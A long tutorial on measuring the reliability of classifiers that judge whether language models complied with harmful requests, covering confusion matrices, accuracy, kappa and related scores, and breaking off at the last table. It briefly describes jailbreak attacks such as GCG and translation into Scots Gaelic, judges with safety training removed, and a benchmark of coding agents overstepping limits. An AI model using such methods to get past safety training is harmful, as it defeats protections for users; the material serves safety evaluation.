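# Validating an automated classifier of harmful compliance: confusion matrices, per-class specificity and sample size

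## What the classifier does and how it is checked

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. A safety evaluation measures how well that training holds. Evaluators send the model a set of harmful requests, often reworded or disguised to get past the training (a *jailbreak*), and count the responses that help. There can be thousands of responses, too many for people to read at a reasonable cost, so most evaluators use a second program, called the classifier or judge, to label them. The published figure is a count of those labels, so errors in the labels make it wrong, and readers can't detect those errors from the figure alone.

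### From prompt to published rate

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, laid out a sequence that fits most evaluations of this kind. They begin with a list of behaviours, short descriptions of things a model should not do. Their list has 510, of which 400 involve text alone. An attack method turns each behaviour into test cases, the prompts that the model will actually receive; the simplest attack sends the description unchanged. The model answers. The classifier then takes the behaviour and the answer together and returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the average of those ones and zeros:

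$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases for the behaviour $y$, $x'_i$ is the model's response to test case $i$, and $c$ is the classifier.

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 prompts to a model and the classifier flags 60 of the responses. The evaluator then reports a rate of 15%. This is the *apparent rate*, the share of responses the classifier flagged. The evaluator wants to measure the *prevalence*, the share of responses that actually gave harmful help. The two are equal only if the classifier makes no mistakes or its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out.

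Small choices in earlier steps can also change the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which evaluators cut off the response could change the rate by up to 30% when a simple text search classified the responses. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

### Refusing, helping and what lies between

Four labels cover most of the ways a model can respond to a harmful request. Each example below is a response to a request for a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password.

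| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines, bluntly or politely | "I can't write that, but I can explain how to spot one." |
| Harmful compliance | Gives substantive help with the request | A finished email that poses as the reader's bank and asks for a password |
| Partial compliance | Gives some of what the request asked for, with gaps or heavy caveats | A subject line and an opening sentence, then a warning and nothing more |
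| Deflection | Neither refuses nor helps | "Sure, let's do it!", then a paragraph on the history of email |

Partial compliance causes most of the difficulty, because a yes-or-no classifier has to label it as either harmful or not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, uses a five-level human scale: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. It counts the last three as harmful. The HarmBench criteria are stricter about partial compliance and exclude vague or very short instances of a behaviour. The subject line and opening sentence in the table would therefore probably count as harmful under the first scheme but not under the second, even if both were applied correctly.

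The schemes also differ in how they label help that does not work. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success even when, for example, its code has bugs, because they want to measure the model's safety training separately from its skill. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed a similar rule. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful a response would be to an attacker, so it treats a worthless answer like a refusal. Either definition is defensible, but the human labellers need to use the same one as the classifier. Otherwise, the check counts differences of definition as mistakes.

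All of these schemes distinguish not refusing from helping. The deflection in the table shows why, since it opens enthusiastically and contains no refusal but would be useless to a fraudster. Souly and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed a truncated response that seemed to begin a set of dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the full responses, they found them generally vacuous or incoherent. Their experiments also suggest that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. Empty answers are therefore likely to appear where refusals disappear, and a count of non-refusals will overstate the harm.

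*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model might answer correctly, or it might wrongly refuse, saying it cannot discuss violence. Both responses are harmless, so a classifier that detects only harm cannot tell them apart. For this reason, Rao and colleagues built a classifier that labels refusal and harmfulness separately.

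### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest method is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success unless it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It needs very little computation and gives the same result every time. However, it wrongly counts a success when a model declines without using a listed phrase, and misses one when a model apologises and then helps. Mazeika and colleagues tested responses that open with a refusal but then carry out the behaviour. Keyword matching classified 45.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.7% for their trained classifier. It correctly classified 28.2% of randomly chosen harmless paragraphs, which contain no refusal phrases because there was nothing to refuse.

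The second kind is an existing language model that developers train further on labelled examples until it can classify new ones. Examples are WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier, which is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Content-moderation filters look similar, and some evaluators have used them instead, but they are designed for a different task. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can be full of toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be neutral in tone.

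The third kind is a general language model with a rubric, a set of written instructions for grading. Souly and colleagues ask the judge three things: whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1 before combining all three:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

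A refusal sets the first factor, and therefore the whole score, to zero. A compliant but empty answer passes the first factor but scores zero on the second. Other rubrics use a single verdict, as does the judge that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built on Llama 3 in *JailbreakBench*. General models used as judges also have safety training and sometimes refuse to grade. Chao and colleagues had to write a new prompt to get round this, and Mu used a judge model with its safety training removed.

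Newer evaluators tend to split the judgement into more steps. JADES, which Mu tested, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. The pipeline in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, first checks for a refusal, then decodes any disguised text, and then scores the content.

### Checking the labels against people

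Evaluators validate a classifier by comparing its labels with human labels on the same sample of responses. The human label is the *reference label*, and the responses with both labels form the *validation sample*. Often several people label each response, and the majority label becomes the reference label. Because people make mistakes and disagree with each other, Mu uses the word "agreement" with human labels rather than "correctness".

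The four projects from 2024 that set the pattern all worked this way.

- Mazeika and colleagues had people label about 600 responses and reported that the HarmBench classifier agreed with them on 93.2%. They had also used this sample to tune the prompts from which the classifier learned, so the figure is probably a little flattering.
- Souly and colleagues took the median rating of five labellers on each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, their rubric scored responses 0.012 higher than people did on average, and keyword matching scored them 0.484 higher.
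- Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 items, using the majority vote of three experts. Llama 3 with a rubric agreed with the experts on 90.7% and keyword matching on 56.0%.
- Rao and colleagues collected three annotations for each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. The annotators agreed better about whether a response was a refusal than about whether it was harmful.

These tools are still in use, and later checks have not always reproduced the first figures. The clearest case is the HarmBench classifier, which scored 93.2% on the sample its developers had labelled but 78.3% in the comparison by Chao and colleagues, largely because it flagged many of the 100 harmless items they had included for their resemblance to harmful ones. In 2026, Mu ran it on 400 responses from another dataset and got 88.3%, compared with 92.3% for JADES. The classifier was the same each time, but the responses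 and the people labelling them differed, so an agreement figure from one evaluation cannot be assumed to hold in the next.

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) needed a program to separate refusals from compliance and tested three candidates on 200 responses from 32 models. The candidates were a list of 31 refusal phrases from HarmBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions but no worked examples, and the SORRY-Bench judge, a smaller model trained on human judgements of refusal. Two annotators labelled every response, agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion. That gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Quan and colleagues report.

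| Method | Refusals found (of 94) | Compliant responses mistaken for refusals (of 106) | Overall accuracy | Share labelled compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 53 | 4 | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 94.0% | 57.0% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Human consensus | 94 | 0 | – | 53.0% |

When keyword matching labeled a response a refusal, it was nearly always right, with a precision of 93.0%. But its recall, the share of refusals it found, was only 56.4%. It missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly responses in which the model declined in indirect language that matched nothing on the list. Each missed refusal was counted as compliant, so an evaluator who relied on the list would have reported 71.5% compliance where people found 53.0%. The last column shows that the SORRY-Bench judge came closer to the human rate than GPT-4o did, even though it made more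 mistakes, because its mistakes in the two directions partly cancelled out.

Keyword matching sometimes does better. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses, while WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. These figures cover only the 401 of 450 responses on which all three annotators agreed. The other 49 included harder cases, such as a reply to a question about bed bugs in which the model says that it cannot give specific pest-control advice and then offers general information. When those were included, with the majority vote as the reference, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. Leaving out the hard cases probably raised the figure for keyword matching as well.

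The study by Quan and colleagues also shows why a validation result needs to state which class it treats as positive. Their precision of 93.0% and recall of 56.4% are for detecting *refusal*. For detecting compliance, the same 200 labels give a precision of 71.3% and a recall of 96.2%. A reader who didn't know this could wrongly take the 93.0% to mean that flagged compliance was nearly always real.

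From here on, "positive" means harmful compliance. A false positive is a flagged response that gave no substantive harmful help, and it raises the published rate. A false negative is a harmful compliance that the classifier missed, and it lowers the rate. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of harmful compliances that the classifier flags, specificity is the share of all other responses that it leaves unflagged, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Figures from a refusal detector fit these definitions only loosely, even with compliance as the positive class, because "compliant" in such a test means only that the model did not refuse and may include answers that gave no substantive help.

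## The confusion matrix and what accuracy leaves out

In a validation sample, a human and the classifier each label every item as harmful compliance or not. A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts the items with each of the four possible combinations of labels. All the rates in common use are ratios of these counts, so a reader can calculate them from the table but usually can't recover the counts from a single rate.

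### Four counts from one audit

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to four language models, with parts of many requests translated into Chinese or Spanish. Their main judge was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. After the experiments, they checked it on 185 responses drawn at random from each combination of model and language. Two annotators labelled these without seeing the model's identity or the judge's label. They counted a response as unsafe if it supplied operationally useful content that advanced the request, which is close to harmful compliance as defined here. Both annotators gave a definite answer on 183 responses and agreed on 182 of them. Zhou and colleagues settled the few that remained.

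| Human label | Judge flagged it | Judge did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 14 (true positives, TP) | 1 (false negative, FN) | 15 |
| Anything else | 6 (false positives, FP) | 164 (true negatives, TN) | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 165 | 185 |

Five rates follow from the table.

| Rate | What it measures | Formula | In the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of harmful compliances that the judge flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 14/15 = 93.3% |
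| Specificity | Share of other responses that it left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 164/170 = 96.5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that were correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 14/20 = 70.0% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged responses that really were not harmful compliance | TN / (TN + FN) | 164/165 = 99.4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that were correct | (TP + TN) / all | 178/185 = 96.2% |

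Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the human row totals, while precision and negative predictive value are calculated from the judge's column totals. A judge can therefore have a specificity of 96.5% and still be wrong in three out of ten flags, because its six false positives are only 3.5% of the 170 responses that gave no harmful help but 30% of the 20 flags.

Which rate matters most depends on how evaluators use the labels. If they read every flagged response by hand, they can tolerate low precision, because they will remove the false positives as they read. They can't recover the harmful responses that the judge left unflagged, so sensitivity matters most to them. This audit estimated sensitivity from only 15 harmful responses, and one more miss would have lowered it to 86.7%.

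The negative predictive value is high partly because harmful compliance was rare in the sample. Most unflagged responses would have been harmless whatever the judge did, and a program that never flagged anything would have had a negative predictive value of 91.9%.

The same program would also have an accuracy of 91.9%, since it would be right about all 170 responses in the second row. Its sensitivity would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it would flag nothing. The real judge correctly labeled 14 harmful responses that this program would miss, but it also made 6 false positives. Its accuracy was therefore about four percentage points higher, a net gain of eight responses, even though it found nearly all the harmful responses and the program would find none.

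Zhou and colleagues ran a second judge, Qwen3.8-flash from Alibaba, on the same responses, and its matrix differed from the first judge's by one extra false positive. That error lowered accuracy by half a point, to 95.7%, and precision by more than three points, to 66.7%.

### Accuracy depends on the mix of responses

The high score for a program that does nothing follows from how accuracy combines the two kinds of response. Write $N$ for the number of responses and split the correct labels into those on harmful compliances and those on everything else:

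$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{N} = \frac{TP+FN}{N}\cdot\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \;+\; \frac{TN+FP}{N}\cdot\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

The fraction $(TP+FN)/N$ is the prevalence of harmful compliance in the sample, written $\pi$, and $(TN+FP)/N$ is the remainder, $1-\pi$. The other two fractions are sensitivity and specificity. So

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

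In the audit this gives 0.081 × 0.933 + 0.919 × 0.965 = 0.962, as before. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the class proportions in the sample, and here specificity has 92% of the weight. If the judge had missed all 15 harmful responses and made the same six false positives, its accuracy would still have been 88.6%. Accuracy approaches specificity as prevalence nears zero and sensitivity as prevalence nears one, as *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* points out for medical tests.

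Accuracy can therefore change even when the judge stays the same. The effect is largest for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are far apart, and such judges exist. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set. One judge was the trained HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small open models prompted with a short rubric. The published rates imply that the annotators labelled about 270 responses harmful and 326 not, which is enough to calculate the specificities below and the accuracy of a program that never flags a response.

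| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99.4% | 57.1% |
| Never flags | – | 0% | 100% | 54.7% |

The trained classifier missed very few harmful responses but flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The prompted judges were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. On the same 596 responses, the four judges' estimates of the rate of harmful compliance ranged from 3% to 53%, compared with 45% according to human labels.

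Gao describes the two families as failing in opposite ways. This fits the Qwen judges well but not Phi-3.5-mini, which had slightly lower precision than the trained classifier despite its higher specificity. This is possible because precision also depends on sensitivity. When a judge finds fewer true positives, false positives can make up a larger share of its flags even if there are fewer of them.

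These results don't show that prompted judges in general miss most harm. All three prompted judges were small models, and Gao did not tune their prompt, so some of the low sensitivity may come from its wording. The trained classifier also had an advantage, since its developers had used this same set of responses while preparing its training. The table does include a pair of judges with very different errors, and the accuracy identity gives the accuracy each would have on another mix of responses. The next table keeps each judge's sensitivity and specificity as Gao measured them and changes only the share of harmful responses.

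| Share of responses that are harmful | Accuracy of HarmBench classifier | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 45.3% (Gao's sample) | 90.1% | 62.1% |
| 15.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| 5% | 84.7% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 84.2% | 98.3% |

Below a prevalence of about 16%, the judge that misses five harmful responses in six is the more accurate of the two. Prevalence is usually low when a model has good safety training, so an evaluator who validated both judges on such a model and chose by accuracy would pick the judge that misses most harmful responses.

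Precision also moves with the mix, in a way that the following formula makes explicit:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The HarmBench classifier's precision of 83.5% was measured on a sample in which nearly half the responses were harmful. If only 5% were harmful, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 24%, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Precision measured on a validation sample rich in harmful responses is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in an evaluation where such responses are rare.

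There is still a case for using accuracy. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* argues that sensitivity and specificity are theoretical properties only loosely connected to real testing, since neither depends on how many people are ill, and that patients care about whether their own result is correct. On this view, accuracy is useful because it weights sensitivity and specificity by prevalence. The argument works well when the population is fixed and the weights match it. Accordingly, Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, separate a test's accuracy for screening the general public from its accuracy for diagnosing patients in a clinic. Safety evaluators rarely have a fixed population. They validate a judge once and then run it on many models, with some attacks that succeed 2% of the time and others that succeed 90% of the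 time, so no single accuracy figure applies to every evaluation.

### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Even on one fixed set of responses, accuracy doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms, because it weights both kinds of error equally.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used an attack called GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters that weakens a model's refusals when added to the request. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 successful attacks. They then ran nine automated evaluators on the same responses, but left one, the toxicity classifier ToxiGuardrail, out of their main comparison. The accuracies below, calculated from their counts, are for six of these evaluators and a program that never flags a response.

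| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Other responses flagged (of 992) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no verdict with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 98.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 96.7% |
| Never flags | 48 | 0 | 95.4% |
| ToxiGuardrail | 48 | 3 | 95.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% |

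Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and the HarmBench classifier differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 harmful responses and the HarmBench classifier missed 21, for sensitivities of 94% and 56%. Their accuracies are close because the HarmBench classifier had fewer false positives, 6 compared with 20. Anyone choosing between them would want to know about this difference in errors, which accuracy barely reflects.

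At the bottom of the table, ToxiGuardrail had an accuracy of 95.1%, although it flagged only three responses, all of them wrongly. It is designed to detect toxic language, whereas most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in neutral words. Ranking by accuracy puts OpenAI Moderation below both ToxiGuardrail and the program that never flags, even though it found 13 of the harmful responses and they found none. OpenAI Moderation was given only the response and not the request, and many of its false positives were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

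Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one explicit reference point, not as the truth, because one person assigned them using a criterion that other researchers might set differently. For dangerous requests such as hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave any real steps towards the goal. For lower-severity requests such as fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. The criterion affects each classifier's figures. Of the 16 successes against Llama 3 that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews.

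The accuracy identity gives only the effect of changing the mix of responses, with sensitivity and specificity held fixed. In practice, both can differ between studies. On Gao's 596 responses, the HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 84%, so it flagged too many responses. On the responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, it flagged too few, with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 99%. Applying the identity with Gao's rates to the new mix would have given an accuracy of 84.7%, but the actual figure was 97.4%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend algebraically on prevalence, but they do depend on what the responses look like and who labelled them.

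### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Two rates are awkward for ranking judges, since one judge may win on sensitivity and another on specificity. Researchers have therefore proposed several single scores to replace accuracy. *Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

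A judge that never flags gets 50%, and so does a judge that flags everything or guesses at random. The *F1 score* combines precision and sensitivity (it is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

True negatives do not appear in it. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the human labels and the judge's labels, written for yes-or-no data. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to the human ones:

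$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

In the 185-response audit, balanced accuracy is 94.9%, F1 is 0.80 and the MCC is 0.79. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* notes that F1 depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If "not harmful compliance" were the positive class, F1 would be 0.98 for the same labels.

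Changing the share of harmful responses also affects the scores very differently. The next table keeps the audit's sensitivity (93.3%) and specificity (96.5%) and recalculates each score for samples in which 50%, 8.1% or 1% of the responses are harmful. It includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance whose problems are discussed separately below.

| Score | 50% harmful | 8.1% harmful (the audit) | 1% harmful |
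|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 96.4% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| MCC | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

As harmful responses become rarer, the share of flags that are wrong rises to four in five, yet accuracy increases. Balanced accuracy stays the same, while F1, the MCC and kappa all fall. Advocates of these measures disagree about whether a score should fall in this case.

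Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, think it should not. Their concern is choosing a judge for comparing models, and they argue that a score for this purpose shouldn't depend on how many harmful responses happened to be in the validation sample, or on which class is positive. They also give a positive reason for balanced accuracy. Suppose two models truly differ in their rate of harmful compliance. A judge with the same error rates on both models will report a gap equal to the true gap multiplied by

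$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

This quantity is Youden's J, a score from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is J rescaled to $(J+1)/2$. With a judge whose J is 0.5, the measured difference between models is half the true difference.

One of their examples comes from checking two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. The kappa and MCC rows here are calculated from the counts in that example.

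| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| Other responses flagged (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and kappa, but judge A scores clearly higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. They support this with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1.

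The argument is sound but leaves out sampling noise. J gives the size of the gap that a judge will report, but whether an evaluator can detect that gap also depends on how noisy the counts are, and judge A's many false positives add noise. Suppose two models have true rates of 5% and 10%. Judge A would report a gap of about 3.1 points and judge B a gap of about 2.5, but by a standard calculation of sampling error, the evaluator would need almost exactly the same number of responses to detect the gap with either judge. For rare harms, then, the two judges are about equally good at telling models apart, which happens to match the MCC. The simulation does include sampling noise, but it draws the models' true rates evenly between 1% and 50%, where false positives matter less. It also draws each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of its judges are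 worse than guessing. I would not expect the same margins among judges that evaluators use in practice.

Chicco and Jurman (2020) disagree in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. They recommend the MCC because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the matrix. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also favor it over balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which is also called bookmaker informedness. The 1% column in the table of scores is an example. Most flags there are false, which is reflected in the MCC of 0.43 but not in the balanced accuracy of 94.9%.

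Much of this disagreement is about what the score is for. Balanced accuracy measures how well a judge handles each kind of response, so it suits a judge that will be used on different models. The MCC and F1 measure how far to trust the judge's labels on one particular mix of responses. None of the three separates misses from false alarms, and Collot and colleagues advise looking at the confusion matrix alongside any single score.

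### Cohen's kappa when harmful compliance is rare

Two labellers who both answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither has read the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, if each labeller had given the same number of yeses and noes but at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

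A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction can be drastic. One of the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini, refused nearly everything. Of its 2,691 responses, the main judge flagged 5 and the second judge flagged 19, with only 1 response in common. That leaves 4 flagged by the main judge alone, 18 by the second judge alone and 2,668 by neither. The calculation runs as follows:

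$$P_o = \frac{1 + 2668}{2691} = 0.99182$$

$$P_e = \frac{5}{2691}\cdot\frac{19}{2691} + \frac{2686}{2691}\cdot\frac{2672}{2691} = 0.99111$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.99182 - 0.99111}{1 - 0.99111} \approx 0.08$$

With unrounded figures the result is 0.081. So the two judges agreed on 99.2% of responses but had a kappa close to zero. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) writes kappa as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The judges disagreed on 22 responses, and random labels with the same totals would disagree on about 24.

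Statisticians have argued for decades over whether a result like this is a defect of kappa. In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates with worked tables. The first is that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. If two raters agree on 85 of 100 cases, kappa can be 0.70 when yes and no are about equally common, but 0.32 when both raters say yes to most cases. The second is that raters who lean in different directions can get a higher kappa than raters who lean the same way. The paper gives two tables with 60% agreement in which kappa is 0.13 when both raters favour yes and 0.26 when one favours yes and the other no.

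Some evaluators of AI systems have taken the first paradox as a reason to discount low kappas. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between a Gemini judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, and attributes negative values largely to the rarity. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided validation sets and reports raw agreement and two substitutes. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is $2P_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is small when one label dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) found that AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement in conditions where kappa fell sharply. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised.

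These substitutes are all high for the two judges of GPT-5.4-mini, with PABAK at 0.98 and AC1 and the B-statistic both at 0.99. But the judges flagged 23 responses between them, and only one of those was flagged by both, so kappa, at 0.08, is a much better indication of whether they recognise the same harm.

Other researchers read low values as a warning for this reason. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges gave the same verdict when a response was translated into other languages. For two judges deciding whether a response was a refusal, the verdicts matched 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two sets of labels, was 0.00. The researchers accept that rarity can lower such scores, but they conclude that the raw agreement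 reflected how common one label was, and that high agreement indicates reliability only when alpha is also high. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) goes further, choosing kappa over F1 on the grounds that kappa handles unbalanced classes well.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement on positives and agreement on negatives separately. With $a$ for the responses that both labellers flag, $b$ and $c$ for those that only one of them flags, and $d$ for those that neither flags, the two figures are

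$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad p_{\text{neg}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

For GPT-5.4-mini, agreement on harmful compliance is 8.3% and agreement on everything else is 99.6%. The second pair of raters above agreed on 85 cases out of 100, with a kappa of 0.32. Their agreement was 91% on the common label and 40% on the rare one. Reporting agreement separately for each label resolves most of the paradox.

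This is because kappa approaches $2a/(2a+b+c)$ when $d$ is very large compared with the other counts. That limit is the agreement on positives, and also the F1 score when one set of labels is the human reference. In the figures already given, kappa and agreement on positives are close, at 0.081 and 0.083 for the two judges of GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.33 and 0.34 for the audited judge at a prevalence of 1%. A low kappa on rare harms therefore means poor agreement about the harms, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the judge misses them. At 1% prevalence, the audited judge would still find 93% of harmful responses, and its kappa would be low because false positives would outnumber true ones. When violations are rare and disagreements are few, kappa can be negative only if the judge and the annotators did not agree on a single violation, so the negative values in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* are a more serious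 finding than a quirk of the formula.

Comparing kappas from different samples can still be misleading when harmful compliance is rarer in one of them. The two judges used by Zhou and colleagues had a kappa of 0.21 on harmful compliance by the model DeepSeek in a pilot study and 0.88 in the main study. Harmful compliance was rarer in the pilot, at 1.0% of responses against 4.4%, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the lower kappa. The main study's counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.62 if prevalence fell to 1.0% and the judges still differed in the same way. Rarity therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest came from the judges disagreeing more often in the pilot about which responses were harmful.

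## Per-class rates with three or more labels

Many judges choose from more than two labels, such as refused, complied and deflected. Sensitivity and specificity are defined for two classes, so an evaluator must first reduce the larger table to two-by-two tables. The standard way is to make one for each label, treating that label as positive and all the others as negative. Warrens (2014) describes this collapsing in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*. A label's "per-class specificity" is the specificity in its own table.

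### One label against the rest

Suppose that people and a judge both label the same 200 responses to harmful requests. The counts here are invented.

| Human label | Judge: refused | Judge: complied | Judge: deflected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 130 | 2 | 8 | 140 |
| Complied | 1 | 24 | 5 | 30 |
| Deflected | 6 | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 137 | 35 | 28 | 200 |

The judge matches the human label on 130 + 24 + 15 = 169 responses, an accuracy of 84.5%. With "complied" as the positive label, the table collapses to this:

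| Human label | Judge: complied | Judge: anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Anything else | 11 | 159 | 170 |

Sensitivity is 24/30, specificity is 159/170 and precision is 24/35. The 159 true negatives include 8 refusals that the judge labelled as deflections and 6 deflections that it labelled as refusals. These 14 mislabelled responses still count as true negatives because neither their correct label nor the judge's label is compliance.

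In general, write $n_{kk}$ for the responses that both people and the judge gave label $k$, $n_{k+}$ for all those that people gave it, $n_{+k}$ for all those that the judge gave it, and $N$ for the total. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}_k = \frac{n_{kk}}{n_{k+}} \qquad \text{precision}_k = \frac{n_{kk}}{n_{+k}} \qquad \text{specificity}_k = \frac{N - n_{k+} - n_{+k} + n_{kk}}{N - n_{k+}}$$

Standard software does the collapsing automatically, for example scikit-learn's *multilabel_confusion_matrix*, a function in a popular Python library. The three labels give these rates:

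| Label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
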